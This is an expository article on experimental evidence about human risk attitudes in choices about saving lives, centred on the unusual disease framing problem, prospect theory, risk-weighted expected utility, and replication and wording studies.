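# Experimental evidence on human risk attitudes in choices about saving lives

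## What a risk attitude toward lives is and how choices reveal it

A risk attitude toward lives is a person's tendency to choose either a guaranteed number of survivors or a gamble that saves the same number on average. Psychologists, economists and philosophers have studied such attitudes since about 1980, mostly by asking people to imagine that they run a rescue or a public health programme and must pick between two plans. These attitudes matter for policy because measures against disease, accidents and disasters usually change the chances of death without fixing in advance how many people will live. They are hard to study because people's answers change with things that don't affect the number of survivors, including whether the experimenter describes each plan by how many people live or how many die.

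*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) contains what is probably still the best-known problem in the field. A disease threatens 600 people, and there are two programmes to choose between. One will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

### Expected survivors

The expected number of survivors is an average. Multiply each possible number of survivors by its probability, then add up the results:

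Sure option: 1 × 200 = 200

Gamble: (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200

Both options save the same expected number of lives, so someone who is risk neutral about lives, and therefore ranks options by this number alone, is indifferent between them. Someone who prefers saving 200 people for certain is risk averse about lives, and someone who prefers the gamble is risk seeking.

If a lottery picks which 200 people the sure option saves, each of the 600 has a one-in-three chance of living under either programme. The programmes differ only in whether people live and die together. Under the gamble, either all 600 die or none do (economists would call this a mean-preserving spread), while under the sure option exactly 400 die.

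Reading an attitude off a choice takes some care. A risk-neutral person who has to tick one of two boxes will tick one, and the answer then looks just like a risk-averse or a risk-seeking one. One remedy is to allow a third answer. Yeo, in *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, describes a ship's captain who can save 45 of 50 people for certain or take a 90% chance of saving all 50. Respondents say whether morality requires the sure rescue, requires the gamble, or permits either. (Yeo asks about duty on purpose. A squeamish person might judge the gamble required and still prefer not to take it.)

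Researchers can also vary the number of people saved for certain until the chooser is indifferent between that option and the gamble. Economists call that number the gamble's certainty equivalent. Suppose a person would give up a one-in-three chance of saving 600 people for 150 certain survivors, but for no fewer. That person is risk averse, because the gamble saves 200 people on average, and the gap between 150 and 200 measures how risk averse they are.

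### Where risk aversion can come from

The oldest explanation for why someone would take the sure 200 is the value curve, a function that gives how much the chooser values saving a given number of lives. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, the chooser multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. If the value of saving some number of people is the square root of that number, the sure option is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth 1/3 × √600, or 8.2. The chooser prefers the sure option because the curve is concave, meaning that it flattens as it rises. The first 200 lives add 14.1 units of value, and the next 400 add only 10.4. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) describes the feeling behind such a curve: people who consider the two cases separately will probably not feel much difference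 between saving 87 lives and saving 88.

Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015), in *Scope Insensitivity*, write curves of this family as R = X × N^b, where N is the number of lives, X is the response to one life and the exponent b sets how the curve bends. The square root is the case b = 1/2. In the choice about 600 people, the sure option is worth 3^(1−b) times as much as the gamble. The chooser is therefore risk averse if b is below 1, indifferent if b equals 1, and risk seeking if b is above 1.

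A concave curve may misdescribe the person, though. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip between $0 and $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theorists have to give them both a concave curve. That looks wrong for Bob, because his caution has nothing to do with how much he values the money.

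Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives Bob's caution a place of its own. Take a gamble with a worse outcome x₁ and a better outcome x₂, where p is the probability of the better one. Its value is

u(x₁) + r(p) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]

Here u is the value curve and r is the risk function, which never falls as p rises and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The chooser starts from the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, scaled by r(p). If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If every life counts the same, u is the number of survivors. With r(p) = p², the gamble on the 600 people is then worth 0 + (1/3)² × 600, or about 67 lives. So a person can value all lives equally and still choose to save 67 people for certain over taking the gamble. With r(p) = √p, the same gamble is worth about 346 lives, and the person is risk seeking.

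The rule extends to gambles with many outcomes. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak, 2017) describes it as starting with the value of the worst outcome and adding each successive improvement, weighted by r applied to the probability of doing at least that well. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) instead gives each outcome a weight that depends on its own probability and the probability of getting a strictly better outcome. In the 600-person gamble, with r(p) = p², saving everyone gets one ninth of the weight and saving nobody gets eight ninths.

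Go back now to the square-root chooser and ask how many certain survivors are worth 8.2 units of value. The answer is again about 67. One of these people cares less and less about each further life, the other cares equally about all of them, and they put the same price on the gamble. The agreement does not depend on the one-in-three chance. Whenever the worse outcome is that nobody survives, a square-root curve and r(p) = p² give the same certainty equivalent at every probability. **The choice about the 600 people therefore cannot separate the two explanations.**

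A gamble that is certain to save some people can distinguish the two choosers. One such gamble saves 600 people with probability one third and 150 otherwise, for an expected 300. The square-root chooser is indifferent between this gamble and saving 267 people for certain, while the chooser with r(p) = p² is indifferent between it and saving 200 for certain. Experimenters who want to recover a value curve need choices like this and an assumption about what the curve represents. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, doubts that the curve in such a fitted model isolates how a person values outcomes, even when the model predicts that person's choices well.

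The remaining explanation is probability weighting, in which the chooser treats a stated probability as larger or smaller than it is. Someone who values lives linearly but responds to a one-in-three chance as if it were 0.30 will value the gamble at 0.30 × 600 = 180 lives, less than the sure 200. The arithmetic for this gamble is the same as Buchak's with r(1/3) = 0.30, and the two accounts differ mostly in the purpose of the weights. Psychologists use them to describe how people respond to stated chances, whereas Buchak treats r as part of rational deliberation, a person's considered view of how much risk of something worse to accept for a chance of something better. Defenders of expected utility dispute that r has a place in rational deliberation.

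Some evidence suggests that people use some form of probability weighting in choices about lives. In a question about an epidemic, Tversky and Kahneman found that most respondents thought a sure loss of 75 lives was worse than an 80% chance of losing 100. Yet most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100. The second pair divides both probabilities in the first by ten, which cannot change the ranking under expected utility theory, whatever the shape of the value curve. The 75 deaths seem to have looked worse when they were certain.

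### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, combines a value curve with probability weighting. Take a prospect that yields x with probability p, yields y with probability q, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Its overall value is

π(p)v(x) + π(q)v(y)

where v is the value curve and π is the weighting function. The weights run from π(0) = 0 to π(1) = 1. Low probabilities get more than their due, moderate and high ones get less, and the weights on p and 1 − p add up to at most 1.

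The larger departure from expected utility is that x and y are gains or losses, measured from a neutral reference point whose value is zero. The curve v is typically concave for gains and convex for losses, so it flattens as either grows, and it is steeper for losses than for gains.

A reference point can change while the final outcomes stay the same. Tversky and Kahneman show this with money in their 1986 report *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*. They asked one group to imagine being $300 richer and to choose between a sure gain of $100 and an even chance of gaining $200 or nothing. In this group, 72% chose the sure gain. Another group imagined being $500 richer and chose between a sure loss of $100 and an even chance of losing $200 or nothing. In that group, 64% gambled. Both groups were choosing between ending up $400 richer for certain and an even chance of ending up $300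 or $500 richer.

Wording can do the same with lives. The natural reference point is that all 600 people die under a gain wording, "200 people will be saved", and that all 600 live under a loss wording, "400 people will die". The table shows the calculations for both wordings, first with a square-root curve and accurate probabilities, then with linear value and the illustrative weights π(1/3) = 0.30 and π(2/3) = 0.60.

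| Assumption | Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root curve | Gain | +14.1 | +8.2 | Sure option |
| Square-root curve | Loss | −20.0 | −16.3 | Gamble |
| Weighting only | Gain | +200 | +180 | Sure option |
| Weighting only | Loss | −400 | −360 | Gamble |

Either ingredient alone is enough to reverse the preference, and the reversal matches the majority choices Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1981. The extra steepness for losses doesn't contribute to the reversal, because doubling every loss in the table leaves the order of the options unchanged. If v and π are both straight lines, the options tie under either wording, so Tversky and Kahneman attribute framing effects (differences in choice that come from wording alone) to the curvature of the two functions.

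### Deaths and survivors are one quantity

Description invariance is the principle that different descriptions of the same options should yield the same preference. Tversky and Kahneman regard it as so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. A reversal violates this principle, and no single value curve over the number of survivors can fit both answers.

Let f be any function that assigns a value to the final number of survivors among the 600 people at risk. Under the gain wording, the sure option is worth f(200) and the gamble is worth 1/3 × f(600) + 2/3 × f(0). The loss wording has the same probabilities and describes the same outcomes: "400 people will die" leaves 200 survivors, "nobody will die" leaves 600, and "600 people will die" leaves none. Each option therefore has the same value under both wordings, so f ranks the two options the same way.

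Any rule that depends only on the probabilities of the final numbers of survivors gives each option the same value under both wordings, so it cannot account for different choices under the two wordings. This includes rules that use a function of deaths, because any such function is also a function of survivors (put 600 − s wherever the number of deaths appears). It includes rules that use the share of the group saved for the same reason. It also includes Buchak's rule when applied to final survivors, since the gamble is then worth f(0) + r(1/3) × [f(600) − f(0)] under both wordings, whatever f and r may be.

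On the square-root curve, the first of 600 people saved adds 1 unit of value and the last adds about 0.02. The first death therefore lowers the value by about 0.02, and the last lowers it by 1. So if each further life saved matters less to a person than the one before, that person must, on the same curve, find each further death worse than the one before. The value curve in prospect theory can flatten for both lives saved and lives lost only because the chooser measures from a different starting point each time.

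The proof does not apply to risk-neutral people, who value the options equally under both wordings and so can let the wording decide without being inconsistent. An experimenter can test whether such indifference explains people's choices by making the favoured option slightly worse, say 190 certain survivors instead of 200, and checking whether they still choose it. The proof also assumes that readers understand the two wordings as the same options, with "200 people will be saved" meaning that the other 400 die.

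### Why lives might count linearly

A concave value curve is easy to defend for money, because a second thousand dollars goes to someone who already has the first. Lives are different, because the 201st survivor gains nothing from the survival of the other 200. If every life has equal worth, the value of saving people is the number saved times the value of saving one. Dickert and colleagues treat this linear relationship as one of the normative standards for judging people's responses.

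Not everyone accepts this. Slovic allows that further deaths may count for more once they threaten the extinction of a whole people or species, which would be a defensible reason to choose the option that saves 200 people for certain. The philosopher John Taurek denied that the good of saving one person adds to the good of saving another. If he is right, no curve can relate the number of lives saved to their total value.

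Someone can value lives linearly, counting each additional life saved the same, and still be risk averse, as Bob would be if he treated lives the way he treats money. Yeo knows of no explicit argument that morality requires risk neutrality, but notes that it follows from linear value together with expected utility theory. Someone who accepts linear value can reject expected utility theory, perhaps because of a duty to guard against the worst outcome. Others have argued for the gamble out of solidarity, since it gives everyone in danger a chance of being rescued together.

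### Why the choices are hypothetical

Economists who study attitudes to money can pay people according to what they choose, but they can't make real deaths depend on people's choices. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, call studies of choices about many lives "hypothetical by necessity". They add that few respondents have ever had to think like a social planner, and that respondents usually consider the problem in isolation, ignoring what a programme costs society. They conclude that the findings generalise only to a limited extent but are still a good place to start.

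It is hard to infer a risk attitude from officials' real decisions, because officials rarely face two programmes with known probabilities and equal expected survivors, and their choices also reflect budgets, law and politics. Tversky and Kahneman repeated one of their problems about money with real payoffs and got a similar pattern of choices, which gives some reassurance that hypothetical choices resemble real ones. Experiments cannot directly check whether the same would hold for lives.

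## The disease problem in its two wordings

The problem about 600 people first appeared in a short classroom questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman asked students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for an outbreak of an unusual disease from Asia, and to assume that the scientific estimates of each programme's results were exact. One group read the options described as lives saved, and a second group read them described as deaths.

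| Group | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain wording (152 students) | 200 people saved: 72% chose it | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 that no one is: 28% |
| Loss wording (155 students) | 400 people die: 22% chose it | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 that 600 do: 78% |

Most students chose the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording, where the share choosing the sure option was 50 percentage points lower. Tversky and Kahneman also report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, but give no figures for either group.

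Older papers use the name "Asian disease problem", but many researchers now write "unusual disease problem". *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) uses the newer name to avoid tying the disease to a country or region.

### Prospect theory with measured parameters

It is easy to pick a curve and a set of weights that make prospect theory produce this reversal. A harder test is to take the numbers from somewhere else. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated them from choices about money. They recruited 25 graduate students for three one-hour sessions each, and had them choose repeatedly between a gamble and a series of sure amounts. The value curve that fitted best was x^0.88 for gains and −2.25 × x^0.88 for losses of size x (medians across the students). The weight on a probability p was

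w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

with c = 0.61 for gains and c = 0.69 for losses.

Under the gain wording, the gamble offers a one-third chance of a gain of 600, and the formula gives one third a weight of 0.336. Under the loss wording it carries a two-thirds chance of a loss of 600, and two thirds gets a weight of 0.564. Dividing the value of the gamble by the value of the sure option gives

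Gain wording: 0.336 × (600/200)^0.88 = 0.336 × 2.63 = 0.88

Loss wording: 0.564 × (600/400)^0.88 = 0.564 × 1.43 = 0.81

The gamble is worth 88% as much as the sure gain, so the chooser takes the sure option. It is only 81% as bad as the sure loss, so under the loss wording the same chooser gambles. The theory gets both majorities right with parameters that have nothing to do with lives. (The 2.25 cancels.)

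Converted back into numbers of people, these ratios imply that under the gain wording this chooser would give up the gamble if about 174 people were certain to survive. Under the loss wording, the gamble is as bad as about 313 certain deaths, so the chooser would give it up only if about 287 people were certain to survive. The predicted difference due to wording alone is more than 110 lives.

One third is close to the point where the weighting function for gains crosses from overweighting to underweighting, so its weight of 0.336 is almost accurate. The predicted preference for saving lives with certainty therefore comes almost entirely from the curve of the value function. With the curve alone, the ratios would be 0.88 for the gain and 0.95 for the loss, so most of the predicted preference for gambling with deaths comes from the low weight on two thirds.

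This is decent support for the theory's prediction about which option more people choose, but not about how many choose it. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, points out that prospect theory has no error model, meaning it doesn't account for how choices scatter around the prediction. Taken literally, it predicts that everyone with these parameters will choose the sure gain and reject the sure loss.

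### Replications and pooled estimates

*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) provides the best evidence on the effect's usual size. It collected 6,271 answers to the disease problem in 36 samples, 11 of them from outside the United States. Its version of the story named the participants' own country and omitted the word "Asian".

They measured the effect with Cohen's d, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They estimated it at 1.13 in the original experiment and 0.60 in their own (99% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.67). The wording had a statistically significant effect in the expected direction in 86% of the samples and in the opposite direction in none. The effect varied across samples no more than chance would produce, and it did not depend on the country or on whether the experiment was run in a laboratory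 or online.

By Kühberger's conversion, a d of 0.60 corresponds to the difference between 36% and 64% of people making a given choice. The direction of the 1981 result is very well established, but the effect was larger than is typical. Quoting its 72% and 22% as the normal result overstates the effect by a factor of nearly two.

Pooled estimates from the published literature are mostly somewhat lower. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis combined more than 200 effects from about 30,000 participants and found d = 0.31, but it included gambling and business tasks that are not much like the disease problem. *A meta-analytic review of framming effect*, by Piñon and Gambara, covered 51 studies from 1997 to 2003 and found 0.437 for risky choices. For studies that closely resemble the disease problem, the most useful figures come from *The effects of framing, reflection, probability, and payoff on risk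 preference*, by Kühberger and colleagues (1999). On average, 63% of participants chose the sure option under gain wording and 41% under loss wording, a gap of 22 points.

Journals tend to publish positive results, which inflates averages of this kind. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) tried to correct the 1998 estimate with p-curve, a method that infers an effect's size from significant results alone, so unpublished nonsignificant results can't distort it. The corrected estimate was 0.52, higher than the original 0.31. Kühberger concludes that framing research has no publication bias.

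That conclusion is premature because p-curve can overestimate effects. *Conducting Meta-Analyses Based on p Values* (van Aert, Wicherts and van Assen, 2016) shows that this happens when the true effect differs a good deal between studies, as it does here. Steiger and Kühberger found values from 0.16 to 0.91 depending on the design. The result from Klein and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because they included every sample regardless of its result.

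A large international survey during the COVID-19 pandemic, which Kühberger also reviews, gave a similar figure of about 0.61 across 49 countries, on a closely related scale. But *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic* (Gaines, 2025) found almost no effect when it put a reworked problem to 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020. Respondents imagined that they ran their state's pandemic policy. Ending all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and they could choose between two slower ways of reopening, with the usual probabilities. A third of the respondents read about lives saved, a third about deaths, and a third about both.

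The share choosing the sure option was only about 5 points higher under the gain wording than under the loss wording, and the difference was not significant. With roughly 330 people per wording, the margin of error on the difference is about 8 points either way, so it is well below the usual 22 points even allowing for sampling error.

Gaines expected a real epidemic to make people think harder, which might weaken the effect. His own subgroups showed the opposite pattern. The gap was about 20 points among the 134 respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID-19, and 6 points among the 353 who did not. It was also larger among respondents who had lost sleep over the pandemic than among those who hadn't. These subgroups are small, however, and the differences could be noise.

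Gaines also compared his result with 11 others from 2020. Most of these effects were at least as large as the one in the multi-laboratory project, but none was as large as the original, and they were similar whether the disease was COVID-19 or an invented one. His version also changed the wording of the sure option to say that it would save "200 of those 600 people", which makes the remaining 400 harder to overlook. Several rival explanations of the effect depend on whether people fill in the unstated part of each option.

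### A shift is not always a reversal

The term "framing effect" refers to two different results. In the stronger one, which researchers call a two-way effect, most people take the sure option under the gain wording and most gamble under the loss wording. In the weaker one, called a one-way effect, more people gamble under the loss wording than under the gain wording, but the majority may choose the same option under both.

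Kühberger gives an example with 30 people per group. Ten choose the sure option under gain wording, and three choose it under loss wording. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but two thirds of the gain group gamble, although prospect theory predicts that they will be risk averse.

A shift in choices between the two wordings is enough to show that description invariance is violated. If two groups are alike and the wording moves 20% of the choices, then at least 20% of people would answer differently under the other wording, whichever option the majority chooses. But to show that people are risk averse about lives saved and risk seeking about lives lost, the experimenter has to find opposite majorities under the two wordings.

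The pooled figures of 63% and 41% show a modest two-way effect, with 59% gambling under the loss wording. They also don't fit the calculation above very well. If a ratio further from 1 meant a larger majority, the loss wording should produce the larger one. It did in 1981, by 78% to 72%, but in the pooled studies the gain wording did, by 63% to 59%.

### What changes the size of the effect

Most versions of the problem use 600 people and chances of one third and two thirds, so researchers long knew little about other numbers. In 2022, DeKay and colleagues ran an experiment that varied many features at once. They used human lives, money, animals and crops, 13 different probabilities, and stakes from a tenth to ten times the usual size. According to Kühberger, the effect held up across almost all of these variations and averaged about 26 percentage points.

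With its 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts opposite majorities under the two wordings only when the chance of saving everyone is between about one quarter and three quarters. Suppose the chance is 5%, so that the sure option saves 30 of the 600 people. The gamble is then worth 1.84 times as much as the sure option when outcomes are described as lives saved, and is 0.89 times as bad when they are described as deaths. The theory therefore predicts that people will gamble under both wordings. At 90%, it predicts that they will take the sure option under both.

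Some evidence suggests that the effect persists when the probabilities change. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated an earlier experiment on environmental problems in which 30% of participants had chosen the gamble under gain wording and 61% under loss wording. They reproduced its main findings with 1,119 Chinese participants, and again with 892 other people who answered a problem about contaminated water with probabilities of 25%, 47% and 72%.

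Results from smaller groups look much more erratic. One experiment put problems about human lives to separate groups of 50 people at six probability levels, with these shares choosing the gamble:

| Stated probability | "Survive" wording | "Die" wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 74% | 14 |
| 25% | 44% | 64% | 20 |
| 40% | 68% | 66% | −2 |
| 60% | 56% | 58% | 2 |
| 75% | 26% | 86% | 60 |
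| 90% | 60% | 64% | 4 |

Only the gaps at 25% and 75% are statistically significant. Prospect theory predicts a full reversal at 40% and 60%, where the wording made no visible difference. But if the true gap were 22 points everywhere, an experiment with groups of only 50 would miss it about four times in ten, so four misses out of six are not very surprising. The average gap is 16 points. A jump from 2 points to 60 and back to 4 is hard to explain with any smooth weighting function, and some of it is probably chance.

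Wyszynski and Diederich analysed an experiment in which each student made 480 quick choices about diseases, with chances of 30%, 40%, 60% or 70%. The 43 students whose data they kept gambled on 39.9% of the gain trials and 60.1% of the loss trials.

The stated probability affected choices even more than the wording did. Students gambled on roughly a quarter of the trials when the probability was below one half and on roughly three quarters when it was above. The loss trials alone cannot account for such a steep rise, so students must also have gambled more on likely gains than on unlikely ones. The 1992 parameters predict the opposite, because the gamble's value falls from 92% of the sure gain at a 30% chance to 73% at a 70% chance. These students may have followed a simpler rule, such as gambling when the odds look good.

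**Number at risk.** The same students gambled more often when about 20 to 80 people were in danger than when 100 times as many were. A value curve such as x^0.88 cannot explain this, since multiplying every outcome by 100 leaves the ratio between the two options' values unchanged. The number at risk changed how willing the students were to gamble overall, which is separate from how much the wording affected their choices. DeKay and colleagues found that the wording effect generalised well from 60 lives to 6,000.

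The format of the numbers may matter more than their size. Mueller-Trede and colleagues (2018) found that wording outcomes as gains or losses makes less difference when people read them as proportions instead of absolute numbers.

Several experiments have found larger framing effects when people must answer quickly and smaller ones when they have to deliberate. This fits the common view that the effect comes from fast, intuitive thinking. However, Kühberger finds no consistent relationship between thinking style and the effect, although this view predicts that people who enjoy careful thinking (those with a high "need for cognition") should be less susceptible. Skill with numbers also makes little difference.

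The experiment with groups of 50 also included problems about money. Averaged over the six probabilities, the wording shifted choices by about the same amount for money (17 points) as for lives (16 points), but people gambled more often with lives. With money, 23% gambled under the gain wording and 40% under the loss wording, compared with 52% and 69% with lives. The sure option was at least as popular as the gamble every time with money, so the effects there were only one-way. A third set of problems, about health, produced a larger average gap of 26 points.

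Estimates from choices about money seem to carry over to lives fairly well for the effect of wording, but badly for the overall level of risk taking. The 1992 parameters may therefore predict the right majorities in the disease problem but still misdescribe how people weigh lives.

### How many people would change their answer

In the 1981 experiment, each group saw only one wording, so nobody knows what any of the students would have chosen under the other. Kühberger writes that about 75% of participants showed the effect and the remaining 25% did not, but these figures are shares of two different groups, so we can't use them to work out who would have switched.

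They do set limits. Suppose the two groups were alike, and let s be the percentage of people who would take the sure option under both wordings. The 1981 results then imply four types of people:

- sure option both times: s
- sure option for gains, gamble for losses: 72 − s
- gamble for gains, sure option for losses: 22 − s
- gamble both times: 6 + s

No percentage can be negative, so s lies between 0 and 22. Between 50% and 72% of people would therefore reverse in the direction prospect theory predicts, and up to 22% would reverse in the other direction. If the two answers were unrelated across people, these shares would be 56% and 6%. The pooled shares of 63% and 41% are much less informative, since anywhere from 22% to 59% of people could reverse in the predicted direction.

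In a 1981 discussion of a pair of money problems, Tversky and Kahneman wrote that their theory predicts a shift in the group as a whole, but not a reversal for every individual. Someone with a strong enough preference for one option will keep it under either description.

Wyszynski and Diederich note that people who are shown both wordings may notice that the two problems match and repeat their first answer to be consistent, and that effects are often smaller in such studies. Experimenters try to hide the match by leaving a gap between the two versions or, as with the 480 quick choices, by placing them among many others.

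Some people who change their answer between the two wordings would also have changed it if they had read the same wording twice. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated some of their money gambles in a later session of their 1992 study, the correlation between a person's first and second valuations averaged only 0.55. To count the people who change their answer because of the wording, an experimenter would have to repeat each version and subtract the changes that occur when the wording stays the same.

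## Experiments that change the wording to find the cause

The disease problem describes the sure option less completely than the gamble. People read that "200 people will be saved" but are not told what happens to the other 400, whereas the gamble's two outcomes account for all 600. Under the loss wording, the sure option mentions the 400 deaths and leaves out the 200 survivors. Switching from one wording to the other therefore changes both the verb, from "saved" to "die", and the part of the sure outcome that people read about.

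Kühberger argues that this gap in the sure option could cause the framing effect. Experimenters have tested the idea by filling the gap, by shortening the description of the gamble to match, and by adding single words that clarify what the numbers mean. According to prospect theory, none of these changes should matter as long as readers understand the outcomes and keep the same reference point.

### Whether "200" means "at least 200"

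In 2014 the psychologist David Mandel proposed that many people read "200 people will be saved" as a minimum. People often use numbers this way in ordinary speech (someone who needs 20 signatures can hand in 25). If readers also take "400 people will die" as a minimum, the two sure options are no longer equivalent, because saving at least 200 of 600 people is better than letting at least 400 die.

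In an extreme case, a reader might think that every number of survivors from 200 to 600 is equally likely under the gain wording, and that every number of deaths from 400 to 600 is equally likely under the loss wording. This reader would expect the sure option to save an average of 400 people under the gain wording and 100 under the loss wording, and the gamble to save an average of 200 under both. The reader could therefore be risk neutral about lives and still choose the sure option under the gain wording and the gamble under the loss wording.

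Mandel tested the proposal with a version about 600 people in a war-torn region. Participants chose an option and then said how they had read the number in the sure option. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) reports that 64% answered "at least", 30% "exactly" and 6% "at most". The framing effect appeared only among the "at least" readers. *Cognitive Style and Frame Susceptibility in Decision-Making* (2018), a later paper from Mandel's department, reports that the few "at most" readers showed the reverse effect.

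Other participants read a sure option that stated both outcomes, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". Only 24% took the number as a minimum, while 59% took it as exact. When both options were described in full, the wording had no detectable effect on choices.

The explanation given for the numbers also affects how people interpret them. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71% of readers took "200 saved" to mean at most 200, and 64% took "400 will die" to mean at least 400. Both readings make the sure option look worse than the gamble, so the framing effect should disappear. An earlier experiment by Jou and colleagues (1996) used the same explanation and found no framing effect.

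This evidence is suggestive, but participants reported how they had read the number only after they had chosen. In *Framing effects from misleading implicatures*, Yeo relays Chick and colleagues' objection that participants may have picked whichever reading made their choice look most reasonable. If so, readings would correlate with choices even if they had no influence on them. The experiment also had only 147 participants, too few to say much about the minority who read the number as exact.

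### Adding the word "exactly"

A more direct test is to write "exactly 200 people will be saved". Mandel tried this too, in an experiment with 228 people. *Exactly* (Simmons and Nelson, 2013), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, gives the results. With the original text, 58% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 26% under the loss wording. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%.

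The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group, the drop could easily be chance (p = 0.293). The margin of error on the 16-point gap is about 22 points either way, so the result is compatible with no framing effect or with one larger than the original 32 points.

Yeo also reports how consistently people in the same experiment chose across the wordings. With "exactly" before the number, 73.3% chose consistently, and with "at least", 67.7% chose inconsistently. The second figure is less striking than it sounds, because adding "at least" makes the two sure options different.

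Simmons and Nelson repeated the experiment online with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite the word "exactly" (p < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using "exactly" in a yearly classroom version. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 25% under the loss wording. This 38-point gap is well above the usual effect.

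Chick and colleagues (2016) trained participants to fill in whatever an option left out, and framing effects still appeared. *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026) reviews these experiments and concludes that a framing effect may arise when the gain and loss wordings are ambiguous in different ways, but does not seem to require this difference. The "at least" reading probably contributes to the effect in the standard problem, but it can't fully explain it.

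### "Some" and "none"

Fuzzy-trace theory offers an explanation of framing effects that doesn't depend on exact numbers. In *Fuzzy-trace theory and framing effects in choice*, Reyna and Brainerd (1991) start from the principle that people prefer to reason with the gist of information rather than its details. The simplest gist of a quantity is whether there is some of it or none.

Under the gain wording, people simplify the sure option to "some people will be saved" and the gamble to "some people will be saved or no one will be saved". Both options include saving some people, so the choice comes down to saving some or saving none, which favours the sure option. Under the loss wording, the sure option becomes "some people will die" and the gamble becomes "some people will die or no one will die". Only the gamble includes the possibility that no one will die, which favours the gamble. People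 make finer comparisons, such as more against less, only if this crude one fails to separate the options.

One prediction is that framing effects will occur even without numbers. Reyna (2012) reports in *A new intuitionism* that the effects grow when experimenters delete the numbers from the problem. This is hard to explain with prospect theory, which requires numbers for its calculations.

A sharper test deletes one of the gamble's outcomes from its description. Prospect theory assigns a value of zero to an outcome in which nobody is saved, so omitting it shouldn't change the gamble's value. In fuzzy-trace theory, the effect depends on the contrast between saving some people and saving none, so it should vanish when this outcome is omitted. If the text mentions only the zero outcome ("a 2/3 probability that no people will be saved"), both theories predict a larger effect than usual.

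Kühberger and Tanner ran this test in 2010 with 558 people and four environmental problems involving contaminated water, crops, fish and a forest. Zhou and colleagues repeated it in China. The table shows the share of people who chose the gamble, first under the gain wording and then under the loss wording.

| Outcomes stated for the gamble | Prospect theory predicts | Fuzzy-trace theory predicts | Kühberger and Tanner | Zhou and colleagues |
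|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Effect | Effect | 30%, 61% | 44%, 65% |
| Only the non-zero one | Same effect | No effect | 52%, 48% | 57%, 54% |
| Only the zero one | Larger effect | Larger effect | 23%, 78% | 31%, 76% |

Fuzzy-trace theory got all three rows right in both studies, and again when Zhou and colleagues varied the probability.

An account based on how people fill in missing information also predicts the middle row, so that result does not single out fuzzy-trace theory. Someone who reads only that there is "a 1/3 probability that 600 people will be saved" doesn't know what happens otherwise, and may suppose that some people survive then too, which would make the gamble more attractive. Under the loss wording, the reader may suppose that some people die in the unstated case too, which would make the gamble less attractive.

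Zhou and colleagues also varied the gamble's average outcome. In a problem about children made ill by polluted water, the sure option always protected the health of 10 children, and the gamble had a 25% chance of protecting everyone at risk. With 32, 40 or 48 children at risk, the gamble protected 8, 10 or 12 on average. In these three cases, 44%, 49% and 50% of people gambled under the gain wording, compared with 70%, 63% and 70% under the loss wording.

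These results make it unlikely that the framing effect comes from indifference between equally good options. Under the loss wording, 70% gambled even when gambling meant two more sick children on average. The expected numbers also had little effect on choices. Under prospect theory with the 1992 parameters, the gamble is worth 81% of the sure gain when 32 children are at risk and 116% when 48 are, but the share who gambled rose by only 6 points.

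### Matching the descriptions

Most of these experiments compare texts that differ in more than the verb. In *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, DeKay and Dou (2024) varied whether each option mentioned its good part, its bad part or both, which makes nine combinations under each wording. They tested all 18 on 906 people online and 521 students. Which parts the options mentioned made a large difference, but a considerable framing effect remained.

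DeKay's 2026 experiment repeated this with 1,697 American adults. Each person read four problems in the same format, about a drought, an investment, a wildfire threatening animals and a disease threatening 3,000 people. The table pools the four problems and gives the percentage of choices for the gamble.

| Sure option mentions | Gamble mentions | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good part | Good part | 36.7 | 52.2 |
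| Both | Good part | 43.9 | 64.2 |
| Bad part | Good part | 62.0 | 82.3 |
| Good part | Both | 23.8 | 25.5 |
| Both | Both | 25.0 | 34.9 |
| Bad part | Both | 35.2 | 47.5 |
| Good part | Bad part | 11.3 | 20.7 |
| Both | Bad part | 17.9 | 28.3 |
| Bad part | Bad part | 20.9 | 29.6 |

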